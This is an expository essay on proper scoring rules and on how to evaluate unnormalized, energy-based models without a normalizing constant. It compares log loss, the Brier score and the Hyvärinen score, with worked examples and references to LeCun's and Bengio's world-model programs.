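# Proper scoring rules that do not require a normalizing constant

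## Honest forecasts, scoring rules and the normalizing constant

A probabilistic forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a bell curve over the noon temperature, assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of something not yet observed. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast Q once the outcome y is known. It returns a penalty S(Q, y), so lower is better. The rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the lowest average penalty can do no better than report its true beliefs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where Brier in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Forecasting tournaments such as Good Judgement Open and Metaculus now use proper scoring rules to grade their participants.

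Most scoring rules require a forecast made of probabilities that add up to one. Many machine-learning models instead give each outcome a weight, which shows only how plausible that outcome is relative to others. Turning the weights into probabilities means dividing them by their total, the normalizing constant, which is usually infeasible to compute for an image or a long sequence of events. Whether such models can still be tested fairly matters in practice because prominent AI researchers disagree about whether a machine that predicts the world should use probabilities at all.

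### Why honesty gives the lowest score

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) describes forecasting as a game against Nature. You quote a distribution Q, Nature reveals y, and you receive the penalty S(Q, y). If you believe P, your expected penalty S(Q, P) is the average of S(Q, y) with y drawn from P. The rule is proper if S(P, P) ≤ S(Q, P) for every Q you might quote, and strictly proper if equality holds only when Q = P. Both properties depend on the class of permitted forecasts, such as all distributions with a smooth density, and a rule can be proper for one class but not for a larger one.

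The Brier score for a yes-or-no event shows how this works. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let q be the announced probability of rain. The penalty is (q − y)², which comes to (1 − q)² on a wet day and q² on a dry one. A forecaster who believes that rain has probability p therefore expects to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the forecast does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so shading the forecast in either direction raises the expected penalty. With p = 0.7, the honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21; announcing 90% raises it to 0.25, and announcing certainty raises it to 0.30.

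The absolute distance |q − y| looks just as reasonable as a scoring rule but lacks this property. Under it, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4q, which is 0.42 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for announcing certain rain. Forecasters scored this way minimize their expected penalty by rounding every probability to 0% or 100%.

The expected penalty under every proper rule splits into two parts, as it does for the Brier score. The entropy, H(P) = S(P, P), is the expected penalty for a forecaster whose beliefs are correct, and it reflects the uncertainty of the outcome. For the Brier score it is p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.25 for a coin flip and zero when the outcome is certain. The divergence, S(Q, P) − H(P), is the extra expected penalty for forecasting Q when the truth is P. For the Brier score it is (p − q)². For log loss, the penalty −log q(y), the entropy is Shannon's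 entropy and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Plotted against p, the entropy p(1 − p) forms an arch over the interval from 0 to 1. For a fixed announcement q, the expected penalty is a straight line in p, tangent to the arch at q. The tangent lies above the arch everywhere except at q, so a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by announcing q = p. For any other q, the vertical gap between the line and the arch at p is the divergence. Other concave entropies also give proper rules through their tangents, and Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that, under mild conditions, every proper rule arises this way. Dawid and Musio add a more concrete construction, which starts from any decision problem and sets the penalty to the loss from acting on the quoted distribution.

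There are many proper scoring rules, and the choice among them matters. All of them give the true distribution the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data.

### Calibration and the parts of a score

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster reason to report its beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if events occur about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain.

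Calibration is one ingredient of the average score. For any proper rule, the expected score splits as

expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate, so it reflects the difficulty of the problem and does not depend on the forecaster. Miscalibration is the average divergence between each forecast and the actual frequencies of the outcomes when the forecaster issues it. Discrimination measures how far those frequencies depart from the base rate, which shows how well the forecasts separate likely occasions from unlikely ones.

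Suppose half of all days have an 80% chance of rain and the other half a 20% chance, so the base rate is 50%. Three forecasters receive the following Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% or 20%, correctly | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Says 90% or 10%, overconfidently | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Says 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

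If an event happens on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell one day from another, and an overconfident forecaster can be far more useful despite being miscalibrated. Calibration alone is therefore a weak requirement, though it is the one that matters most to someone who has to act on a stated probability. To find how much of the average score comes from miscalibration, one has to group the occasions by forecast and count how often the event happened in each group.

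All three terms depend on the scoring rule's divergence and entropy. The overconfident forecaster's miscalibration is about 0.044 nats under log loss (the nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) and 0.01 under the Brier score, even though the errors in the forecast are identical. This dependence will matter for rules that measure error in ways less directly related to event probabilities than these two.

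### Models that supply only relative weights

An energy-based model assigns each possible outcome y a number E(y), its energy, which is low for plausible outcomes and high for implausible ones. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the standard link to probability:

q(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum or integral of exp(−E(y)) over all possible y.

Z is the normalizing constant, which physicists call the partition function. An unnormalized model supplies E, and hence the weights exp(−E(y)), without Z. Adding the same constant to every energy multiplies all the weights and Z by the same factor. This leaves the density unchanged, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes, so only differences in energy affect it.

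Z is easy to compute when there are only two outcomes. If rain has energy 0 and dry weather has energy 1, their weights are 1 and 0.368, so Z is 1.368 and the probabilities are 73% for rain and 27% for dry weather.

Now suppose the outcome is a small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ such images, roughly 10²³⁶, and Z has one term for each. A computer adding a billion billion terms per second since the Big Bang would have added about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Color and realistic resolution make the number of terms far larger. The number of possible trajectories grows in the same way. A system with ten possible states at each of 100 time steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories.

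Z can be easy to compute even when the number of possible histories is huge. If the energy of a history is a sum of terms that each link two neighboring steps, a step-by-step recursion computes Z for those 10¹⁰⁰ histories in about 10,000 multiplications. For a bell curve, Z has a known formula. Z is hard to compute when the energy has no such structure, which is generally the case for a large neural network that takes in a whole image or trajectory at once.

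A model that predicts y from a context x has a separate constant Z(x) for every context, so a model of how the world responds to actions has one for each combination of situation and action. Z also changes with every parameter update during training, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out, so the result of a lengthy calculation would be out of date one step later.

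People accept an unknown normalizing constant mostly because it gives them more freedom in designing the model. A model that has to produce normalized probabilities needs a special architecture, such as one that predicts a sequence a piece at a time and normalizes each piece, whereas an energy can be almost any function. Energies can also be added together. In Dai and Du's robot example, one energy covers plausible trajectories, another the destination and a third the obstacles. Trajectories with a low total energy satisfy all the requirements, and no retraining is needed. However, the total has its own Z, which can't be computed from the constants of the parts alone.

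### How log loss fails without the constant

If a judge who lacks Z puts the raw weights into log loss, the penalty is −log exp(−E(y)), which is just E(y). A forecaster can then multiply all its weights by 1,000 and lower its penalty by ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats, on every outcome. In the weather example, the penalties of 0 for rain and 1 for dry weather become −6.9 and −5.9, although the probabilities are still 73% and 27%. Multiplying by a million lowers the penalty by 13.8 nats. The penalty can fall without limit, so the forecaster with the largest multiplier would win a contest judged this way.

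Log loss computed properly is immune. Written out in terms of the energy, it is

−log q(y) = E(y) + log Z,

and multiplying the weights by 1,000 raises log Z by exactly the 6.9 nats that E(y) loses. The log Z term does more than cancel a common factor. Extra weight placed anywhere, including on outcomes that never occur, increases Z and so raises the penalty. It is the part of the formula that makes a forecaster pay for hedging.

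The same failure occurs in training. A model trained only to lower the energy of the data it sees can do so by lowering the energy of everything. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, call this collapse and treat preventing it as the key challenge of training energy-based models. Training with the full log loss prevents collapse by lowering the energy of real data while raising the energy of samples drawn from the model. But raising the energy of those samples is hard in high dimensions, according to *NAE, Statistically* (2026). The paper also warns that a standard autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input) has no link to likelihood without a partition function.

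Other familiar scoring rules have the same problem. The Brier score for many outcomes includes the sum of every outcome's squared probability, so computing it requires Z and then a second sum of the same size. Dawid and Musio find this problem in the whole family of Bregman scores, which includes both log loss and the Brier score.

### Two programs for world models

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will be observed, possibly given an action. Yann LeCun, of New York University and AMI Labs, recommends abandoning probabilistic models in favor of energy-based ones, and building world models that predict in an abstract representation space (*World Models*, slides for a lecture at Brown University, April 2026). In earlier slides, he gives the reason that probabilistic models are "intractable in high-dim continuous domains" (LeCun, 2025). He again rejected predicting pixels in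 his September 2026 keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV, as reported in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. In the models published by Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, the energy is the error between the predicted and actual representations, and computing it does not require the normalizing constant Z.

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI program needs the probabilities themselves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence, and uses "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". A guardrail then withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from releasing it exceed those from abstaining by more than a set factor. *Latent Coherence* (2026), an outside study, notes that the correct Bayesian posterior uniquely minimizes the training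 objective, which is much like strict propriety with the posterior in place of the true distribution. Each question has only two possible answers, so normalizing their probabilities is trivial. The difficulty is instead in keeping the answers to a vast number of questions consistent with one another.

### Grading a model that has no Z

A model of LeCun's kind may predict very well. But to rely on it the way Bengio's guardrail relies on its predictor, we need to know whether an unnormalized model can be scored in a way that rewards honest forecasts, and what a good score would guarantee.

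The multiply-by-1,000 trick shows that, at minimum, rescaling the weights must not change the score. One option is to estimate Z and use log loss. Another is the Hyvärinen score, which uses only the slope and curvature of log q at the outcome, neither of which changes when q is multiplied by a constant. A third is the energy score, which compares the outcome with samples from the forecast. Sampling from an energy-based model doesn't require knowing Z, though it is often laborious.

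"Score" and "energy" each have two meanings in this subject. "Score" can mean the penalty a scoring rule assigns, but in machine learning it more often means the gradient of log q(y). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses "score function" in that second sense; "log-density gradient" is the unambiguous name. The energy score is unrelated to the energy E(y) of an energy-based model and can be computed for forecasts that involve no E(y). Waghmare and Ziegel explain that it is called the energy score because its formula resembles the potential energy of central forces in physics.

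For a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence is the squared error in the probability that a user wants to know, so a small divergence means a small error in that probability. A rule that avoids Z has a different divergence, and a small value of it need not mean a small error in the probability of a particular event. A good score also doesn't make that probability available, because calculating it still requires Z. The chance of harm, for example, is the total weight of the harmful outcomes divided by Z, the total weight of all outcomes.

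## The case for normalized probabilities and log loss

Log loss requires probabilities that add up to one, so scoring a model without its normalizing constant Z means giving up log loss. There are good reasons to keep it. Log loss is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the outcome that occurred. Its divergence measures the storage wasted by compressing data with the model, or the winnings lost by betting with it, and a small divergence limits the error in every event's probability at once.

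### Bernardo's theorem

Suppose two forecasters both give rain a 50% chance. One splits the other half equally between snow and dry weather, and the other gives all of it to dry weather. If it rains, log loss is 0.69 for both, but the Brier score for several outcomes is 0.375 for the forecaster who split the remainder and 0.5 for the one who didn't. The Brier scores differ because they add the squared probabilities of the outcomes that did not happen to (1 − q(y))². This difference is odd, because rain is no evidence about how to divide the remaining half between snow and dry weather. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) connects the objection to the likelihood principle, the principle that data bear on a hypothesis only through the probability the hypothesis gave them.

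Some scoring rules depend only on the outcome y and the probability q(y) that the forecast gave it, so they have the form S(Q, y) = s(y, q(y)). Bernardo (1979) showed in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* that log loss is essentially the only proper rule of this form when there are more than two outcomes. The proof takes a few lines if s is differentiable.

A forecaster who believes P expects to pay the sum of p(y) s(y, q(y)) over all y. Start from the honest forecast and move a tiny amount of probability from outcome j to outcome i. If honesty is optimal, this cannot change the expected penalty to first order, so

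p(i) s′(i, p(i)) = p(j) s′(j, p(j)),

where s′ is the derivative of s with respect to the probability. Now consider other beliefs with the same p(i), in which some probability has moved between j and a third outcome k. The left side is the same as before, so the right side cannot depend on p(j). Repeating this with smaller values of p(i) covers every p(j) between 0 and 1. Hence p s′(y, p) equals a single constant, −c, for every outcome and every probability. Integrating s′ = −c/p gives

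S(Q, y) = −c log q(y) + b(y).

The term b(y) does not involve the forecast, and c must be positive for the honest forecast to get the best expected score. For densities, *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) uses a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the density integrates to one, which serves the same purpose as moving probability from j to i. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a version of the result in 1966, and *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) shows that it holds without assuming differentiability.

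The theorem requires a third outcome. With only two, p(j) is always 1 − p(i), and the Brier score is a counterexample because its penalty, (1 − q(y))², depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that happened.

The proof also depends on normalization, because without it the forecaster could raise q(i) without lowering the probability of any other outcome. If the penalty for a single proposition is −log q when it is true and zero when it is false, someone who believes it with probability p expects a penalty of −p log q, which is lowest at q = 1 whatever p is. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) therefore distinguishes this basic log score, which is not strictly proper, from the measure it generates, which is strictly proper only in a weak sense.

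The theorem constrains rules that do without Z. A scale-free rule gives the same penalty when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive constant, so if it used only the outcome's own weight, the penalty could not depend on that weight. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states that, for discrete outcomes, no nontrivial proper rule is both scale-free and dependent on the outcome's weight alone. A nontrivial scale-free proper rule therefore has to use the weights of other outcomes too or, for continuous outcomes, the slope of the density.

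Log loss also fits the way a Bayesian decides which forecaster to trust. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gave 80% to what happened while the other gave 40%. Bayes' rule moves your odds to 2 to 1 in favor of the first. The logarithm of those odds is the difference between their log losses, added up over all their forecasts. According to *QSL Comparison*, of the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic rules, only the logarithmic one is consistent with this way of weighting experts.

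### Wasted bits and lost winnings

Arithmetic coding uses forecasts to compress a sequence of symbols. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into pieces whose widths are the forecast probabilities of the first symbol. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, cuts that piece according to the forecast for the second symbol, and so on. The width w of the final piece is the product of the forecast probabilities of the symbols that occurred, and writing down a number inside it takes about −log₂ w bits. The file's length is therefore the forecaster's total log loss in bits, apart from a small rounding overhead, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains. A forecaster cannot shorten every file by inflating its weights, because the pieces would no longer fit inside the interval.

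The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes when the code is based on a wrong forecast. Suppose four kinds of weather have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The ideal code uses 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits for them, an average of 1.75 bits a day. A code based on a forecast that all four are equally likely uses 2 bits every day, so the divergence is 0.25 bits, or 0.17 nats.

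The link to betting goes back to Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Let a market give outcome y the probability m(y) and pay 1/m(y) for each dollar staked on it. A bettor who divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to q multiplies it by q(y)/m(y) when y occurs. The logarithm of that multiplier is the market's log loss minus the bettor's. If the truth is P, the expected growth of log wealth is

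KL(P, M) − KL(P, Q),

which is the formula behind *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that includes betting markets. The bettor makes money in the long run only by having a smaller divergence than the market.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the market puts it at 50%. A bettor who says 70% gains 0.082 nats per bet, or about 8.6% in typical growth. A bettor who says 90% favors the correct side but loses 0.071 nats per bet, and after 100 bets typically has less than a thousandth of the original stake. Under the Brier score, this bettor and the market both have a divergence of 0.04, since each is off by 20 percentage points, but under log loss the bettor's divergence is 0.154 and the market's is 0.082. Log loss is the right measure for someone who reinvests everything, though it matters less to someone who makes small bets of a fixed size.

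### Sequences, units and sample size

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log q(y₁, …, yₙ) = −log q(y₁) − log q(y₂ | y₁) − … − log q(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses this chain rule to compute the compressed length of a text from a language model's loss on each token (a word or part of a word). The KL divergence also splits into the average divergence at each step. A judge can therefore see at which steps a world model does badly, and scoring a trajectory step by step gives the same result as scoring it all at once.

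Unlike other rules, log loss gives the same total whether outcomes are scored one at a time or as a single joint forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to heads on each of two coin flips. The Brier score, summed over the possible outcomes, is 0.5 per flip, or 1.0 in total. If the judge instead treats the pair as one forecast with four equally likely outcomes, the Brier score is 0.75. Log loss is 1.39 nats either way.

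Differences in log loss also do not depend on the coordinates used to record the outcome. Changing x to z = f(x) divides every density by the same factor |f′(x)|, which cancels in the ratio p/q inside the KL divergence. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit raises every forecaster's log loss by ln 1.8, about 0.59 nats, without changing the differences between forecasters. Those differences also stay the same when switching from a length to its logarithm, even though the factor then varies with the outcome.

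A scoring rule's dependence on scale matters more when outcomes vary by different amounts than when only the units change. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, consider two normally distributed quantities with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If a forecaster makes the same small relative error in both, log loss penalizes the errors equally. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a rule based on distances, penalizes the error in the more variable quantity ten times as much. A model that predicts the more variable quantity well can therefore score better overall than its competitors despite predicting the other poorly. Bolin and Wallin add that this is sometimes desirable. In a model of disease counts by county, treating all scales equally would give more influence to individuals in small counties.

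Log loss also makes good use of limited data. Fitting a model by minimizing log loss is maximum likelihood estimation. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) gives the large-sample variance of the estimate for any proper rule. For log loss, it equals the inverse of the Fisher information, the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach if the model is correct. For example, when we estimate the mean of a bell curve whose spread we know, minimizing log loss gives the sample average. Minimizing the version of the Brier score for densities gives an estimate with 1.54 times the variance, so it needs 54% more data for the same precision.

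### A bound on every event's probability

For someone who has to act on forecasts, the best argument for log loss may be that a small KL divergence limits the error in the probability of any event whatsoever. Let A be an event with true probability a and forecast probability b. Imagine that Nature first reveals whether A happened and then reveals the exact outcome. By the chain rule, the full divergence is the divergence on the yes-or-no question plus a remainder that cannot be negative, so

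KL(P, Q) ≥ d(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The derivative of d with respect to b is (b − a)/(b(1 − b)), which follows from formulas in Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*. Since b(1 − b) is never more than 1/4, the size of the derivative is at least 4|b − a|. The divergence d is zero at b = a, and integrating from there gives d(a, b) ≥ 2(a − b)². Therefore

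|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL/2).

Pinsker's inequality implies that if the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the model's probability for any event is wrong by at most 0.1, including events nobody considered when scoring the model.

For a trajectory, the bound depends on the total divergence across all steps. If a model has a divergence of 0.02 nats at each of 100 steps, the total is 2 nats and the bound is 1, which places no limit on the error in the probability of an event such as a collision during the trajectory. When the forecast depends on context, an average divergence of 0.02 nats limits the average error to 0.1, but the error in a particular context can be larger.

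An error of 0.1 is also large for a rare event. A forecaster with a divergence under 0.02 nats can still give an event with a 1% chance a probability of 0.055%, which is about 18 times too low. The judge also can't calculate the divergence from the average log loss alone, because that loss includes the unknown entropy of the truth. Comparing two models on the same data removes the entropy and gives the difference between their divergences, but both models could still be far from the truth. The bound also doesn't show whether training on log loss gets the divergence low enough to be useful.

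A small KL divergence guarantees more than a small divergence under most other rules does. Painsky and Wornell prove that, for yes-or-no events, the divergence of every smooth, convex proper rule is at most a constant times the KL divergence. A model with low KL divergence therefore also does well under the Brier score and other such rules that its users may choose later. They note that the drawback is slower convergence.

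The reverse does not hold, as Vovk (2015) shows in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* with a sequence in which an event never happens. Suppose a forecaster gives the event probability t^(−0.6) at each step t, starting from the second. The total Brier score never exceeds 4.6, while the total log loss passes 600 nats by the millionth step and keeps growing. Vovk counts a forecaster as optimal if its total shortfall against an ideal predictor with unlimited computing time is bounded, so this forecaster is optimal under the Brier score but not under log loss. The difference comes entirely from probabilities near 0 and 1. If forecasters have to stay between some small ε and 1 − ε, Vovk finds that the two scores agree on which forecasters are optimal.

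### Objections to log loss

Log loss has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and their average loss stays infinite however well they forecast afterward. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites this and a second complaint from the economist Reinhard Selten, that tiny changes in a forecast can change the score a great deal. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it one chance in a million receives a penalty 6.9 nats larger than one who gave it one in a thousand, although the two probabilities differ by less than 0.001.

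Betting offers an answer to both complaints. As *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes, a Kelly bettor who forecasts 0 or 1 and is wrong loses everything, while any forecast in between leaves some money after either result. Forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million also differ by a factor of about 1,000 in the odds, which matters a great deal if the event is a dam failure. A forecaster can also limit the penalty by mixing in 1% of a uniform forecast over N outcomes, which adds at most about 0.01 nats to any penalty and keeps every penalty from exceeding ln(100N). I find this answer convincing for forecasters who can choose their probabilities with care, but less so for large models whose smallest probabilities may be little more than numerical artifacts.

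Outliers are a harder problem. Dawid and Musio point out that a single bad data point can typically have unlimited influence on a maximum likelihood estimate. If 99 thermometers read about 20°C and a faulty one reads 1,020°C, the average is 30°C. The Brier score for densities, with an assumed spread of one degree, gives an estimate close to 20°C because a reading that far out barely affects it. So although the Brier score needed 54% more data when the data were clean, it is much safer when some of the data are wrong.

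The same sensitivity affects the comparison of finished forecasts. Suppose the temperature is 21°C, and one forecaster predicted 20°C with a standard deviation of 0.1, while another predicted 0°C with a standard deviation of 10. Log loss is 48.6 nats for the forecaster who was one degree off and 5.4 for the one who was 21 degrees off. The CRPS reverses the order, with penalties of 0.9 and 15.5. Waghmare and Ziegel count the CRPS's sensitivity to distance as an advantage. It is useful to someone choosing a coat, but not to an engineer who relied on the temperature staying within half a degree of 20°C.

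Log loss for a continuous outcome also requires the forecast to have a density, and a weather center that issues 50 simulated futures has not supplied one. Even when the forecast has a density, if many days have exactly zero rainfall, a forecaster can lower its log loss without limit by putting an ever taller spike at zero. Rounding prevents this. Instruments report a finite number of digits, so the judge can score the probability of each recorded value, and log loss is then never negative. Rounding does little for the 50 simulations, which give most possible values no probability.

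### Models that are normalized by construction

The remaining objection is that Z may be impossible to compute. Defenders of log loss can reply that designers don't have to build models with an unknown Z.

An autoregressive model normalizes a sequence one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a sequence of 1,000 tokens, this means summing 50 million terms, whereas normalizing over whole sequences would mean summing about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The probabilities of whole sequences still add up to one, by the chain rule.

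A flow model handles continuous outcomes by passing random noise of known density, usually a bell curve, through an invertible function. To find the density at y, one runs the function backward to get the corresponding noise, then multiplies the noise density there by a factor for how much the function squeezes or stretches space around that point. The function moves probability around without creating or destroying any, so the total stays at one. The function has to be invertible and the stretching factor has to be practical to compute, which rules out many network designs.

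*Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applies autoregressive models, which are now used well beyond text, to digital audio. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its average log loss in bits is the expected compressed length per token. This makes it possible to estimate compression from the loss without running an encoder. If each token takes 16 bits uncompressed and the log loss averages 8 bits, the file shrinks by half.

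Such a model also gives usable event probabilities. The fraction of 10,000 sampled sequences that contain an event is usually within one percentage point of the model's probability for that event, though very rare events need more samples.

This reply doesn't resolve LeCun's complaint about predicting pixels. By the chain rule, the log loss on a video is the loss on what happens plus the loss on exactly how it looks, given what happens. Whether the car ahead brakes adds at most one bit to a well-informed forecaster's average loss, while the texture of the road can add many thousands. A model can therefore lower its total loss by predicting the texture better, even if it predicts braking worse. The judge can score braking separately, but only after deciding that it matters.

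Building in normalization also does nothing for someone who already has an energy-based model.

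## The case for the Hyvärinen score and other local scores

Differentiating the log-density of an energy-based model with respect to the outcome y removes the normalizing constant Z. Since log Z is the same for every outcome, the gradient is −∇E(y), which neural network software routinely computes. This gradient also determines any density that is positive everywhere. If two such densities have the same log-density gradient everywhere, their logarithms differ by a constant, and that constant must be zero because both densities integrate to one.

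Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed fitting a model by making its gradient match the gradient of the data distribution. ("Score" here means the log-density gradient.) The mismatch is the Fisher divergence,

½ ∫ p(y) |∇ log p(y) − ∇ log q(y)|² dy.

This formula doesn't contain Z, but a judge can't use it directly because it requires the gradient of p, and the judge has only outcomes drawn from p. Estimating the gradient of an unknown density from a sample is hard. Hyvärinen showed that integration by parts makes the estimate unnecessary.

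### From the Fisher divergence to a scoring rule

Take a single variable and write u for the forecast's slope, (log q)′. Expanding the square gives three terms:

½ ∫ p (log p)′² dy + ½ ∫ p u² dy − ∫ p (log p)′ u dy.

The first term doesn't involve the forecast. The second is the average of ½u² over the outcomes, which the judge can estimate from a sample. The third contains the unknown slope of log p, but p (log p)′ is the same thing as p′, so integration by parts gives

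−∫ p′ u dy = −[p u] + ∫ p u′ dy,

where [p u] is the value of p u at the top of the range minus its value at the bottom. If p u vanishes at both ends, only the average of u′ remains, and the judge can estimate that from a sample too. Hence

Fisher divergence = average of {(log q)″ + ½ (log q)′²} + ½ ∫ p (log p)′² dy.

The quantity in braces depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so it is a scoring rule. With several variables the same steps work for each coordinate, and adding up the results gives the Hyvärinen score,

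S(Q, y) = Δ log q(y) + ½ |∇ log q(y)|²,

where Δ stands for the sum of the second derivatives. For an energy-based model this is ½|∇E(y)|² − ΔE(y), so multiplying all the weights by 1,000 no longer helps.

The Hyvärinen score is proper because its divergence, the Fisher divergence, is never negative. Its entropy is −½ ∫ p |∇ log p|² dy, so an honest forecaster's expected score is negative, and it is most negative when the true density is sharply peaked.

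The two terms of the score have opposing effects. With only ½|∇E(y)|², a forecaster could avoid any penalty by submitting the same energy for every outcome, which is another case of collapse. The term −ΔE(y) rewards a forecaster when the outcome falls at the bottom of a valley in the energy, with a larger reward for a steeper valley. Hyvärinen describes this term as a kind of normalization. It is weaker than log Z because log Z penalizes weight placed anywhere, while the curvature depends only on the energy in the immediate neighborhood of the outcome.

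The Hyvärinen score can be computed even when Z is infinite. For example, a constant energy over the whole real line has an infinite Z but a Hyvärinen score of zero. Such a forecast still cannot score better in expectation than the true distribution, because the Fisher divergence is at least zero. Since Z can be infinite, Dawid and Musio use the score to compare Bayesian models whose priors do not integrate to one.

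### What the densities have to satisfy

The derivation requires both gradients to have a finite average square under p, since otherwise it subtracts one infinite quantity from another. It also requires q to be twice differentiable, because the score contains a second derivative. A density with a sharp point at its peak has infinite curvature there, but an outcome almost never lands exactly on that point. The sample average therefore misses a term that the integral includes, and a forecaster can exploit the omission.

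The condition that p u vanishes at the ends of the range is easy to overlook, and Parry and colleagues give an example in which the score fails badly without it. Waiting times follow the exponential density θ₀e^(−θ₀y) for y above zero, and a forecaster announces θe^(−θy). The log density has slope −θ and zero curvature, so the Hyvärinen score is ½θ² whatever the observed waiting time. The forecaster therefore gets the best score by announcing θ = 0, which implies infinitely long waits.

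The score omits the boundary term −[p u]. At y = 0 the true density is θ₀ and the slope of the forecast's log density is −θ, so this term equals −θ₀θ. Adding it to the expected score gives ½θ² − θ₀θ, which differs from ½(θ − θ₀)² only by the constant ½θ₀² and is therefore lowest at the truth. But the judge can't add the term without knowing θ₀.

Parry and colleagues repair the rule by applying the Hyvärinen score to log y, which can take any real value. For the exponential forecast, the score becomes ½θ²y² − 2θy, apart from a constant. Its expected value is (θ/θ₀ − 1)² − 1, so a forecaster again does best by reporting the true rate θ₀. Minimizing the total score over a sample gives the estimate 2Σy/Σy², which has twice the large-sample variance of maximum likelihood and so needs twice as much data for the same precision. Similar transformations work for percentages, pixel intensities and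 other bounded quantities, though each produces a different scoring rule.

A judge also has to check the boundary condition for every pair of densities that might be compared. Parry and colleagues note that two families of densities can each satisfy it while their union does not. This could matter in a contest, where competitors choose their own families.

The last condition is that densities be positive throughout the range. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, adapt a counterexample from Huber. Let g(y) = y⁵e^(−y)/120 for positive y, and let the forecast density be αg(y) to the right of zero and (1 − α)g(−y) to the left. This density is zero only at y = 0. On each side of zero, changing α only multiplies the density by a constant, so the slope and curvature of the log density don't depend on α. A forecaster who gives positive outcomes a 90% chance therefore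 gets the same score as one who gives them a 10% chance, whatever the outcome. The rule is still proper for such densities but no longer strictly proper, and a density that comes close to zero between two groups of outcomes causes nearly the same problem.

### A bell-curve forecast

For a normal forecast N(m, v), with mean m and variance v, the log density is −(y − m)²/(2v) plus a constant. Its slope is −(y − m)/v and its curvature is −1/v, so

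S = −1/v + (y − m)²/(2v²).

If the true mean is μ and the true variance is σ², the average of (y − m)² is σ² + (μ − m)², and the expected score is

−1/v + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2v²).

For any v, the expected score is lowest at m = μ. With m = μ, its derivative with respect to v is 1/v² − σ²/v³, which is zero at v = σ², negative below it and positive above it. The honest forecast therefore has the lowest expected score, −1/(2σ²). This calculation doesn't assume that the true distribution is a bell curve, so the best bell curve has the right mean and variance even when the true distribution has another shape.

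Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a standard deviation of 2°C and three forecasters all get the mean right.

| Forecast standard deviation | Expected Hyvärinen score | Fisher divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 1.000 | 1.125 | 0.807 |
| 2°C | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 4°C | −0.055 | 0.070 | 0.318 |

Log loss and the Hyvärinen score both penalize a forecast that is half as wide as it should be more than one that is twice as wide. The penalty for the narrow forecast is about 2.5 times as large under log loss and 16 times as large under the Hyvärinen score.

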